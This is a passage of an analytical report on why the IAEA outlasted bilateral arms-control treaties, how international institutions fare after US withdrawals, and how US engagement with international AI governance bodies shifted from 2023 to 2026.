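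Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency later that June. In September 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed with Iran's foreign minister on a way to resume inspections, but Iran dropped the arrangement after the agency's Board passed a resolution criticizing Iran in November. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again.

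The Board put off referring Iran to the Security Council for more than a year. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, presents the delay as patience that Iran did not reward. Iran's ambassador gives a different account of the last few months in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi* (Najafi, 2026). He says that Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in Islamabad in June and that the United States violated it three weeks later.

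On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 for the referral, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Security Council is unlikely to do much, since Russia and China can veto any new measure.

An Iranian spokesman replied that any non-compliance resulted from American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). That is a fair explanation for the lack of access, which Iran cut off after the bombing, but not for the June 2025 finding, which came before the first attack and concerned questions that were years old.

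In the three months before the Board's meeting in November 2026, inspectors saw only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Grossi had suggested small technical steps towards resuming inspections. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Washington had met Iran's conditions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

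The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 ended the deal's extra monitoring in stages. The basic inspections at the enrichment plants continued for another seven years, until the United States, which had sponsored the inspections, bombed the plants.

### How the second Trump administration treats the IAEA

In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 organisations. The list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), omits the IAEA, the OPCW and the test ban organisation. It includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms and a centre in Ukraine that found civilian work for former weapons scientists, so a connection with arms control was evidently not enough to keep a body off the list. Trump wrote that his review of other organisations was continuing.

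American statements about the agency have been supportive. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told its General Conference in September 2025 that the United States "resolutely" supported its independence, and called its safeguards a cornerstone of non-proliferation. He also wanted every country to adopt the Additional Protocol (U.S. Department of Energy, *U.S. Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Delivers U.S. National Statement*, 2025). In 2026 the United States joined its European allies in declaring "full support" for the agency's impartial work (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

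Funding is a better measure of support than speeches, and the agency's funding is less reassuring. The Korea Times described a funding crisis in 2026 that left the agency vulnerable to any late American payment.

The United States has been a less helpful member of the NPT. The treaty's members hold a conference about every five years to review it and try to agree on a final document. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused to accept it and complained that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to the members.

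It was the third failure in a row. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a plan for a conference on the Middle East, and Russia objected in 2022 to passages about a Ukrainian power plant that its troops occupied. Viet called the latest failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, because members' obligations do not depend on a final document and no government left the treaty over the dispute. But the treaty's two founding sponsors helped cause all three failures, and the next conference is not until 2031.

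The five recognised nuclear powers still cooperate when it suits them. According to Flatoff and Kimball, they together removed specific disarmament commitments from the 2026 draft. This is the sort of collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe, although here the five were protecting their own arsenals rather than stopping others from building them. The other members also had some influence, and defeated an American attempt to delete support for the test ban treaty.

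### Why the agency outlived the treaties

The IAEA differs most obviously from the ABM, INF and New START treaties in its number of members. It has about 180, whereas each treaty had only two parties and could not continue without both.

The Open Skies Treaty had 34 members, but its sponsor, the United States, still left, and Russia followed. The treaty remains in force among the other 32, who may fly over one another, but most of them had joined to observe Russia. The remaining parties to the Iran deal had a similar problem after the United States withdrew, because they could not give Iran relief from American sanctions. Members can keep an arrangement going only if they can replace what the departing state supplied. If the United States left the IAEA, the other members would have to replace a quarter of the regular budget, which they might manage, and American intelligence and laboratory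 work, which would probably be harder.

A second explanation is that the United States still finds the agency useful. American officials reached that conclusion in 1983, and their conduct since 2025 is consistent with it. They spent more than a year seeking Board votes on Iran, and their case depended on the inspectors' reports. Someone has to enter a damaged plant to weigh its uranium, because satellites can only photograph the plant from outside.

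The agency also requires very little of the United States, far less than the ABM and INF treaties did, so this light burden, rather than the agency's usefulness, may explain why the United States has stayed. But the Open Skies Treaty was also a light burden. It let Russian aircraft photograph the country but did not limit American weapons, and the United States still left because it thought the benefits too small. This slightly favours usefulness as the explanation.

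It is harder to judge whether staff help these bodies last. The bilateral treaties had no independent secretariat to keep the work going. The IAEA's inspectors carried on in Iran after the United States abandoned the deal, and Grossi has kept looking for a compromise since the bombing. But his staff could not stop either war, and in 2026 their technical skill is of little use at the enrichment plants, which they have not been able to re-enter.

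We cannot separate the effect of the staff from that of the membership, because the IAEA has both and the bilateral treaties had neither. The agency has not had to survive an American withdrawal, so its record since 2001 is better evidence of why Washington stayed than of what would happen if it left. The agency's usefulness to Washington is also hard to separate from its membership. Washington can get its own intelligence on Iran, but after the false claims about Iraq it needs findings that other governments will believe, and the IAEA can provide them largely because so many governments belong to it.

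## What the record of American withdrawals shows

The IAEA has never had to operate for long without the United States, but many other institutions have. In *Die Abkehr von Hegemonialmächten aus „ihren“ Ordnungen* (2025), Heinkelmann-Wild extends his earlier count of 115 American withdrawals to 166, covering 1945 to 2024. Only 19 of them date from Trump's first term. Bill Clinton's second term and George W. Bush's first had 20 each. Clinton's happened largely because Republicans controlled Congress. Earlier, Jimmy Carter took the United States out of the International Labour Organization, and Ronald Reagan took it out of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

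Trump's first term led scholars to shift their attention from declining leading states to a leading state that could still support institutions but did not want to. Later studies reached different conclusions about the consequences. According to Heinkelmann-Wild, some treat the loss of support as an important cause of institutional decline, some find no large effect, and a few find that the abandoned institution grew stronger. Debre and Dijkstra found no large effect in 2021, then called withdrawal an important cause of institutional decline in 2022.

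### Who can take a sponsor's place

Heinkelmann-Wild's own theory starts from the damage an exit does to the institution, which loses the capacity the sponsor supplied and the legitimacy its membership gave. Russia, for example, cited the American exit from the Open Skies Treaty to justify its own. Each loss can aggravate the other. An agency without money does its work badly, so governments think less of it and become less willing to fund it.

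When a sponsor leaves, other powerful states can make up for some of the loss. They joined because they expected to benefit, and those with large economies usually benefit most. The departure also gives them a chance to shape the rules and win some prestige. Because there are few of them, they can agree on how to share the cost more easily than the whole membership could, as Snidal argued in 1985.

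The institution's own staff can help too, by raising voluntary donations, defending its work in public and finding compromises between members. Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues (2022) found in *Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations* that officials differed a good deal in how well they could do this. Staff of the UN climate convention thought the American exit from the Paris Agreement was inevitable, so they worked with groups outside government to stop other countries from following. WTO officials lacked the leadership and organisation to plan a strategic response.

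No single substitute can replace everything the United States supplied, so a new leader has to persuade others to contribute. In *Multilateralism without the United States* (2025), Heinkelmann-Wild told Louis that this takes both soft power, meaning the ability to convince others that the institution is worth saving, and enough hard power among the members to do the institution's work.

*United Without the US* (Heinkelmann-Wild) compares two UN agencies to test the importance of soft power. The United States stopped funding the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which works on reproductive health, in 2017, and UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees, in 2018. Both secretariats looked for money elsewhere. UNFPA had a good reputation and the support of many civil society groups, and other governments increased their contributions. UNRWA was controversial and its managers had a poor reputation.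 Some other governments also cut their contributions, and the agency had to reduce its services. The comparison suggests that reputation matters, but UNRWA had also relied on Washington for much more of its income, so reputation may not explain the whole difference.

A sponsor is hardest to replace when it is part of the problem the institution exists to solve. Other countries can pay America's dues, but they cannot cut its emissions or destroy its nuclear weapons. The sponsor may also work against the institution after leaving, as the United States did with its sanctions on Iran, which European governments could not get around. In such cases new leaders contribute more to a less useful institution, and smaller countries have less reason to follow them.

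### Counting the survivors

In the 2021 working paper, Heinkelmann-Wild judged each institution on whether members stayed or kept ratifying, whether they kept up their commitment to it, and whether they still met regularly. He compared the ten years before the American exit with the ten years after, or as many as were available. An institution counted as resilient only if it held steady or improved on all three measures.

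By this standard, 75 of the 115 institutions were resilient. International organisations were resilient more often than agreements, at 40 of 50 compared with 36 of 65. (These two counts add up to 76, so one of the figures is off by one.) The Cold War made little difference.

Heinkelmann-Wild's later counts are much less encouraging. *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?* (2025), a prize essay, summarises his 2024 dissertation, and the German article of 2025 gives new figures.

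| Year of the count | Institutions followed | Resilient | Declined but survived | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 115 | 75 (65%) | 40 (35%), including any that failed | Not counted separately |
| 2024 | 110 | 32 (29%) | 62 (56%) | 16 (14%) |
| 2025 | 130 | 46 (35%) | 67 (52%) | 17 (13%) |

The measure changed between 2021 and 2025. The cases overlap heavily, so the institutions cannot have changed this much in four years. The 2025 article drops meetings as a measure and compares the year before the exit with up to ten years after it. For organisations it measures the share of compulsory dues that members paid, and for agreements the share of signatories that ratified within four years. Agreements, which had the worse record in 2021, also make up 101 of the 130 cases.

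The later counts are probably the better guide, because an organisation can hold its annual meeting long after members have stopped paying for its work. But the fall from 65% to about a third shows how much the answer depends on the definition. Both later counts support a narrower finding, that only about one institution in seven failed completely.

None of these counts shows how much of the decline the United States caused. Many international organisations die or become inactive anyway, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Gray found. To measure the effect of an American exit, we would need to compare the abandoned institutions with similar ones that the United States stayed in, and a list of withdrawals does not include those.

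The 2021 database also groups together very different events. It counts treaties that the United States never joined because the Senate refused to ratify them, funding cuts that may force an agency to dismiss staff, and the five-month American walkout from the IAEA. For a regulator that has to pay inspectors, the record of international organisations is more relevant than the overall figures, but the 2025 count includes only 29 such organisations.

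*(De-)Coding "America First"*, Heinkelmann-Wild's study of Trump's first term, covers 41 challenges to 24 institutions and finds that the institutions were largely resilient. *Trump's defiance of international institutions* (2026), on the International Affairs blog, summarises the result as serious decline or collapse in only a minority of cases. This result is more favourable than the later withdrawal counts, but not every challenge was a withdrawal. Trump threatened NATO and criticised the World Bank without leaving either, and both made concessions. The World Bank set up a fund associated with his daughter Ivanka and chose his candidate, David Malpass, as its president.

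Some institutions also had to last only a short time without the United States. The Loop's *Trump's 'America First' approach has targeted international institutions*, written after Joe Biden's election, described most of the damage as reparable. Biden repaired some of it by rejoining UNESCO and the Paris Agreement, so the record from Trump's first term partly reflects the return of the United States as sponsor.

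### What the resilient institutions had in common

The 2021 paper used logistic regression, a method for analyzing yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each of four factors changed the chance that an institution was resilient.

Heinkelmann-Wild counted the powerful members that remained, using an index of military, economic and social strength and excluding countries that depended too much on American trade. For recent years he counted G20 members instead. He used newspapers, think tank reports and academic work to judge whether the United States was still essential to the institution or was trying to undermine it. He measured institutionalisation by combining features such as binding and precise rules, an independent staff, monitoring and enforcement. He also recorded whether the institution dealt with human rights, because he expected governments to be embarrassed to abandon such institutions.

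| Factor | Estimated change in the chance of resilience | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One more powerful member | +2.5 percentage points | +0.3 to +4.7 |
| The United States is essential or hostile | −29 points | −9 to −49 |
| One unit more institutionalisation | +38 points | +6 to +70 |
| The institution deals with human rights | +28 points | +2 to +53 |

These estimates come from the model with all the control variables, and the ranges are approximate, based on its test statistics. All four factors work in the direction the theory predicts. The estimated chance of resilience rises by 62 percentage points as the number of powerful members goes from none to about 30, though the effect of each one looks small.

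However, the ranges are very wide, so institutionalisation could matter enormously or hardly at all. In the model without controls, its effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the paper marks it as significant. The full model also has ten variables but only 40 cases of decay, while a common rule of thumb is to have about 100 cases for that many variables.

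Once the model accounts for powerful members, the total number of members has no detectable effect. The IAEA's survival may therefore depend less on its 180 or so members than on having Japan, Germany and China among them, though the two effects are hard to separate because large institutions tend to have a larger number of powerful members. Formal exits did not do detectably more harm than funding cuts and refusals to ratify. Longer absences seem to have done more harm than short ones, but the evidence is weak.

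I would expect a large staff to help an institution defend itself, but the paper offers little support for this.

The combined index of institutionalisation predicted resilience, but a staff of more than 50, long founding documents and the delegation of authority to officials did not do so individually. The number of powerful members also had a significant effect, though their share of the membership did not. Heinkelmann-Wild takes the failure of these alternative measures as evidence that his original ones were right. A sceptic could equally conclude that the results depend on the choice of measure.

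Hindsight may also have skewed the judgement about whether the United States was essential. People who write about a collapsed institution are likely to say that it could not have worked without Washington, so the coding may contain some of the outcome it is supposed to explain. The author describes the paper as work in progress and warns that he has found correlations and that only detailed case studies can establish causes.

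In a later book manuscript, Heinkelmann-Wild treats new leaders as the key to an institution's survival and gives less prominence than before to the institution's own strengths. The 2021 results give this some support, because a model with only powerful members and American relevance fits the data better than one with only institutionalisation and human rights.

### Paris and UNESCO

The United States left both the Paris Agreement of 2015 and UNESCO under Trump and rejoined both under Biden, but the withdrawals had different effects. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget. The American exit from the Paris Agreement took away a large emitter's target and much of its money for poorer countries, but each country sets its own target for cutting emissions, so every other government could still carry out its own plans.

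The European Union took the lead on the Paris Agreement, raising its own target and working closely with China, the largest emitter. When President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil threatened to leave as Trump had, the EU used its trade power to keep Brazil in. Other members kept their commitments, and some increased them. By Heinkelmann-Wild's criteria, the agreement was clearly resilient.

Those criteria do not measure carbon emissions, though, and Biden never fully filled the gaps Trump left in climate funding. The formal test was also short. Trump announced the exit from the Paris Agreement in 2017, but the United States was formally out only from November 2020 until Biden rejoined the following February.

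The Obama administration stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, after the members admitted Palestine, and the United States did not return as a paying member until 2023. In 2021 Heinkelmann-Wild cited UNESCO as an example of an institution in severe financial crisis, but by December 2025 he was citing it as an example of successful adaptation. In an interview with his university, LMU's *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test, what's sustaining them* (2025), he explained that the American share of the budget was only about 8% when Washington rejoined. The Trump administration's decision in July 2025 to leave again therefore did UNESCO much less harm.

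Both descriptions of UNESCO may be right, because the agency suffered for years before it learned to manage with less American money. A study that stopped after the first few years would have found only the damage. The Paris Agreement suggests that new leaders can quickly preserve a pact whose members mostly do their own work, but an agency that pays for programmes from a common budget may need much longer to adapt.

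Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris Agreement for the second time on his first day back in office in January 2025. A year later he ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention too. Only members of the convention can belong to the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both, which could raise the question of whether the Senate must consent again.

### The WHO loses its largest donor

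The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the international response to epidemics, among other work. Trump withheld money from it during the Covid-19 pandemic and gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave. European governments and the WHO's staff defended the organisation, and Heinkelmann-Wild counts it among the resilient cases. But Biden cancelled the withdrawal before the one-year notice period ended, so the other members did not have to manage without the United States for long.

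In January 2025, Trump again ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO), and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. Romero and Patrick (2026), in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, report that the United States, until then the largest donor, still owes hundreds of millions of dollars for 2024 and 2025. The WHO has started planning to cut about a quarter of its staff and merge its ten divisions into four. Argentina has since withdrawn too.

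China has promised an extra $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, compared with its previous voluntary contributions of $2.5 million a year. China is set to become the largest state donor, and Romero and Patrick point out that this will strengthen the Chinese influence that Trump gave as a reason for leaving.

This would depart from the earlier pattern. In Trump's first term, Western governments usually filled the gap, and China let the EU lead the response to the American blockade of the WTO's Appellate Body. Heinkelmann-Wild's main exception is UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. The United States left in the 1990s, and other Western governments left or cut their payments. China gradually paid more, gained influence, and used the agency to promote its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure. A German director has recently reduced that influence.

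European governments may be less able to compete for leadership this time. In the LMU interview, Heinkelmann-Wild attributes their weaker response to the rise of right-wing populism, the effects of the pandemic and the threat from Russia. They are spending more on defence and are afraid to provoke the United States, which protects them. Under the rules of the 2021 database, the WHO would probably count as decaying, since it has lost another member and the remaining members have not filled the gap in its budget. It is much too early to say whether the WHO will adapt as UNESCO did.

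### The January 2026 list

Trump's order of January 2026 to leave 66 organisations was less drastic than it sounds, because many of them are small and specialised, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway research laboratories. The most important are the climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, UN Women, the UN's trade and development agency, and the UN Peacebuilding Commission.

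The United States stayed in the UN itself, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, although Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, had called for leaving the last two. Romero and Patrick think the list could be either the high point of American withdrawal or a step towards leaving larger organisations.

The United States also puts pressure on bodies it stays in. In October 2025 the administration threatened tariffs and higher port fees against countries that supported an International Maritime Organization plan that would have set the shipping industry's first binding emissions targets. Because the United States remained a member, this episode would not appear in a database of withdrawals.

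### Leaving what it can afford to lose

Heinkelmann-Wild argues that the United States leaves institutions it cannot control. If it can block decisions or has extra votes, it can deal with its complaints from inside. The figures in his 2025 article, which again include funding cuts and refusals to ratify, support his argument.

| How the institution decides | Organisations abandoned | Agreements abandoned |
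|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 19 of 78 (24%) | 49 of 85 (58%) |
| Unanimity | 3 of 24 (13%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Votes weighted by power | 4 of 27 (15%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

The differences are modest and, with so few cases, could easily be due to chance. Duck of Minerva's *Decoding “America First”* nevertheless used the pattern to predict which institutions Trump would criticise, undermine or leave in his second term. Heinkelmann-Wild (2026), in *The West Must Act Decisively*, says the latest withdrawals fit the pattern.

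Some American withdrawals fit the idea that a great power leaves bodies it cannot control. The United States has stayed in the World Bank and the IMF, where it has weighted votes, and in the Security Council, where it has a veto. It had no veto at the WHO or UNESCO, and it withdrew from both. But it also withdrew from the climate convention and the climate panel, which normally decide by consensus, so American officials could have blocked a good deal from inside. Romero and Patrick's explanation fits these two cases better. They say the administration chose the important bodies on its withdrawal list because it considered their work on the environment, gender and development "woke".

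The United States does not choose at random which institutions to leave, and this affects what we can infer from the survival record. An institution that the United States cannot control probably has other members strong enough to run it. One that it hardly needs, such as the lead and zinc group, may also be able to manage without American membership. Both kinds should survive an American exit more often than the average institution.

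Suppose that half of 100 institutions are self-sufficient and have an 80% chance of surviving an American exit, while the other half are dependent and have a 20% chance. If the United States left 20 at random, about half would survive. If it left 18 self-sufficient institutions and two dependent ones, about 74% would survive. That rate would be accurate for the group, but it would greatly overstate the 20% chance of survival for any dependent institution the United States might leave next.

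The bias could also run the other way. A government may leave an institution that is already failing, in which case some of the later decline would have happened anyway. In 2021 Heinkelmann-Wild acknowledged the selection problem and planned to address it with further statistical work. For now, the record is least informative about the bodies whose loss would matter most, such as the IMF, the World Bank and the IAEA. All three rely heavily on American support, and the United States has never been away from any of them for long.

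## 2023 to 2024: American support for AI governance bodies

Almost nothing depended on the artificial intelligence (AI) initiatives that President Biden's administration backed in 2023 and 2024, whereas so many arrangements depend on the IAEA that the United States would find it hard to leave. In an October 2023 executive order, Biden told the government to lead efforts towards a strong international framework for AI. By the time he left office in January 2025, the United States had backed seven main initiatives, including a domestic institute that worked with foreign institutes.

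| Initiative | Who proposed it | What it required | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, February 2023 | United States | Nothing in law. States promise to apply ten measures to their own forces. | Each state, with the State Department hosting the first full meeting |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Nothing in law. States promise to keep talking. | No common fund |
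| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | United States | Nothing | The US Commerce Department |
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | United States | Nothing in law | No common fund |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Council of Europe | Binding duties for states that ratify, mainly covering public bodies | The Council of Europe |
| Network of AI safety institutes, first meeting November 2024 | United States | Nothing | Voluntary pledges |
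| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | United States and China jointly | Nothing in law | No cost |

### Declarations, a resolution and a network

The United States presented its declaration on military AI at a summit in The Hague. Under its ten measures, armed forces should test AI systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Steene and Jenks (2023), two Pentagon officials, one of whom helped to develop the text, explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that it adds no obligations under international law. The declaration calls for designs and data that auditors can examine, but these auditors would be a state's own defence staff.

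Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* lists many American allies among the countries that had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. China had not endorsed it, and analysts thought it preferred multilateral discussion to limits on its own military options. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries in March 2024, and that they planned three working groups. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

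Britain convened the Bletchley summit to discuss frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the resulting declaration as a landmark. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed it, but they promised little more than to continue their dialogue and meet again in 2024. At the summit, the United States also announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). The Commerce Department put the institute inside an agency it already ran, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute could not compel a company to hand over a model.

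On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, according to the White House's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024). China was not among the sponsors listed on a draft in General Assembly records, but it later added its name, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in return. SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* describes the American text as eight pages of general, non-binding goals.

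Biden and Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made such a statement. When a reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to endorse similar language at a meeting in Seoul, he would not say why China had changed its mind. The two presidents did not set up a way to check whether either country kept to the principle.

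The International Network of AI Safety Institutes came closest to a standing organisation. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think tank paper, Germany and Italy were at first potential members, but Kenya took the last place. The ten members, including the European Union, met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as chair.

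Before the meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model made by the American company Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its command of several languages, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. The exercise did not test the institutes' access to a company's secrets, because Meta had already released the model for anyone to download.

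The network announced pledges of "more than $11 million" for research on fake and other AI-generated content, according to NIST's fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024).

| Donor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million for one year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
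| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, a project of AI developers and philanthropists | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The total is about $11.3 million, counting one year of the Korean and Australian money, and private donors and the AI Safety Fund supplied more than a third of it. None of it was a budget for the network itself. South Korea was spending its share through its own institute, and the American share was for AI work in countries USAID helped, of which research on fake content was only one part.

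### Why Washington took part

The most common motive in official statements is to set standards before other governments do. According to NIST's fact sheet, the United States hoped to avoid a "patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), published by the Pentagon's news service, describes the government as "leading global efforts to build strong norms" for military AI.

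Several of those norms were already American policy. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as an example of the senior oversight that another measure requires. The United States could therefore endorse the declaration without changing much at home, while other armed forces moved towards American practice. Washington similarly modelled the IAEA's safeguards on its own agreements with countries that bought American reactors.

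Officials also talked about risk. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan described a "long-term strategic risk" if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He wanted to start with a simple principle and build on it. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, said AI posed "existential, universal challenges", although her example was deepfakes in political debate.

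The administration wanted to make AI safer without slowing American development of it. The official goals of the military declaration include preserving states' ability to develop and use military AI. When NIST announced the network's first meeting, it also announced an American task force to test models for national security risks. The task force's stated aims were to keep the country's lead and stop adversaries from misusing American inventions.

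There is less direct evidence that Washington wanted to reassure its allies. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* (2023) reported that Vice President Kamala Harris, announcing the first group of endorsements for the military declaration, said "a common set of understandings among nations" would bring order and stability. She did not mention allies in particular. The choice of partners is better evidence, since Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea all endorsed the declaration and belonged to the network, directly or through their own institutes. Allies with weaker AI industries had reason to welcome a say in how the leading country tested its models, but officials seldom cited this when explaining the work.

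### The dispute over companies

Washington also wanted to keep binding international rules away from American companies. Most of the evidence comes from the negotiations over the Council of Europe's convention, the only one of the seven initiatives with legal force.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, began work on the treaty in 2022. The United States was an observer without a vote, but Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, concludes from interviews that it and the European Commission dominated the talks.

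The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a government opted out. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies and their contractors unless a government opted in to more. Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan sided with the United States. All five threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

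Washington had other ways to influence the outcome. According to a Euractiv report, *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023), Washington got the drafting moved to closed meetings that excluded civil society groups and companies. One anonymous source suggested that the Council's staff were lenient towards the American proposal because they hoped Washington would pay to promote the treaty, as it had for an earlier one on cybercrime. That would be a good example of the informal influence Stone describes at the IMF, but a single unnamed source is weak evidence.

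The final text is close to what the United States wanted. Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) applies its rules to public authorities and private actors working for them. Governments must also address the risks from other companies, but they can do so through "other appropriate measures" and can change their approach at any time. This is a little stricter than the American proposal of 2023, which would have let governments leave those companies out. The convention does not cover national defence. It also exempts national security and most research on unreleased systems, which would include a frontier model during training. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole".

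The Biden administration may have been protecting American business, but Hoxtell's interviews suggest a second explanation. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies, so American negotiators had little authority to promise rules for companies. We can't easily separate the two explanations, because both would have led to the same demand. Companies were satisfied either way, and they sent far fewer people to the meetings once a consolidated draft came out in July 2023.

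The United States did, however, argue that the treaty should cover national security, partly so that China could not join without accepting limits on how its security services used AI. The EU's member states had already insisted on exempting national security from their own AI law, and the Commission would not agree. The United States gave way and signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Britain, the EU and seven other states signed the same day, according to the Council of Europe.

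### Why none of them was a regulator

The military declaration, the Bletchley Declaration, the UN resolution and the Lima statement did not create a standing organisation that could set rules or check compliance, as a regulatory body does. The American institute was a national organisation with no power over companies. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the network as a forum and the institute's foreign counterparts as "technical organisations".

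The Council of Europe convention comes closest, because it sets binding rules for states. But it takes effect only after five states, including three Council members, ratify it, and it had not taken effect by January 2025. A conference of its parties will then oversee its implementation, share information and settle questions of interpretation. Hoxtell does not mention inspection among the conference's tasks, and expects much to depend on procedures that the first states to ratify will write.

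None of the seven initiatives therefore allowed international inspectors to enter a laboratory or data centre. Nor did any require the United States to pay dues comparable to those it pays the IAEA. Its $3.8 million pledge covered only one year and was less than 4% of the $105 million it had contributed to the IAEA's regular budget in 2022. The Council of Europe has a regular budget, which was under strain after Russia's expulsion, but the United States is not a member and owes no dues.

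American law gave the initiatives little protection. A president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress, and a commerce secretary can change the work of an institute that Congress did not create. The United States had signed the convention under Biden but had not ratified it. A new president could abandon these commitments without the six months' notice and statement of extraordinary events that the ABM Treaty required of Bush when he withdrew from it.

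The United States could also abandon these bodies with little damage to its other interests. Many treaties and export licences depend on the IAEA's inspections, but none required a finding from the network of AI institutes. The network was also too new to have given governments much information they could not get elsewhere, so Keohane's argument that states keep useful institutions gave little reason to expect them to keep this one.

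If the administration had asked for more than non-binding texts, it might have got nothing. The Senate had rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, and a Congress that had not agreed on AI rules for American companies was unlikely to accept them from an international body. Non-binding texts let Washington bring in China and more than 100 other governments within two years. These texts had the flexibility and speed that Vabulas and Snidal give as reasons for choosing informal bodies, but their enforcement was weak.

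The same loose design reduced what other governments would lose if the United States stopped taking part. Each member of the network ran its own institute, so the others could continue their work. They would have more trouble replacing American expertise and influence over the companies that made the leading models.

In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he replied. He expected some of the administration's work with allies to continue, because "everything doesn't get thrown out". Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI after taking office in January 2025.

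## 2025 to 2026: Washington rejects global AI governance

Three weeks after Trump took office, about 60 governments, including China's, signed a statement at the AI Action Summit in Paris calling for AI to be open, inclusive and safe. The United States and Britain refused. The statement created no legal duties, so signing it would have committed Washington to very little. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. He also complained that some foreign governments were tightening their rules for American technology companies, and told other countries to be wary of AI partnerships with authoritarian states.

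### From Paris to the General Assembly

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI continued to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and was also given the job of resisting burdensome foreign rules on American technology. Its access to models has grown since then. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists testing agreements from May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

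The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and made diplomacy a core pillar. Its diplomatic goals were to export American AI, counter Chinese influence in international bodies, strengthen export controls and coordinate on security risks. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, officials have since focused mainly on exports.

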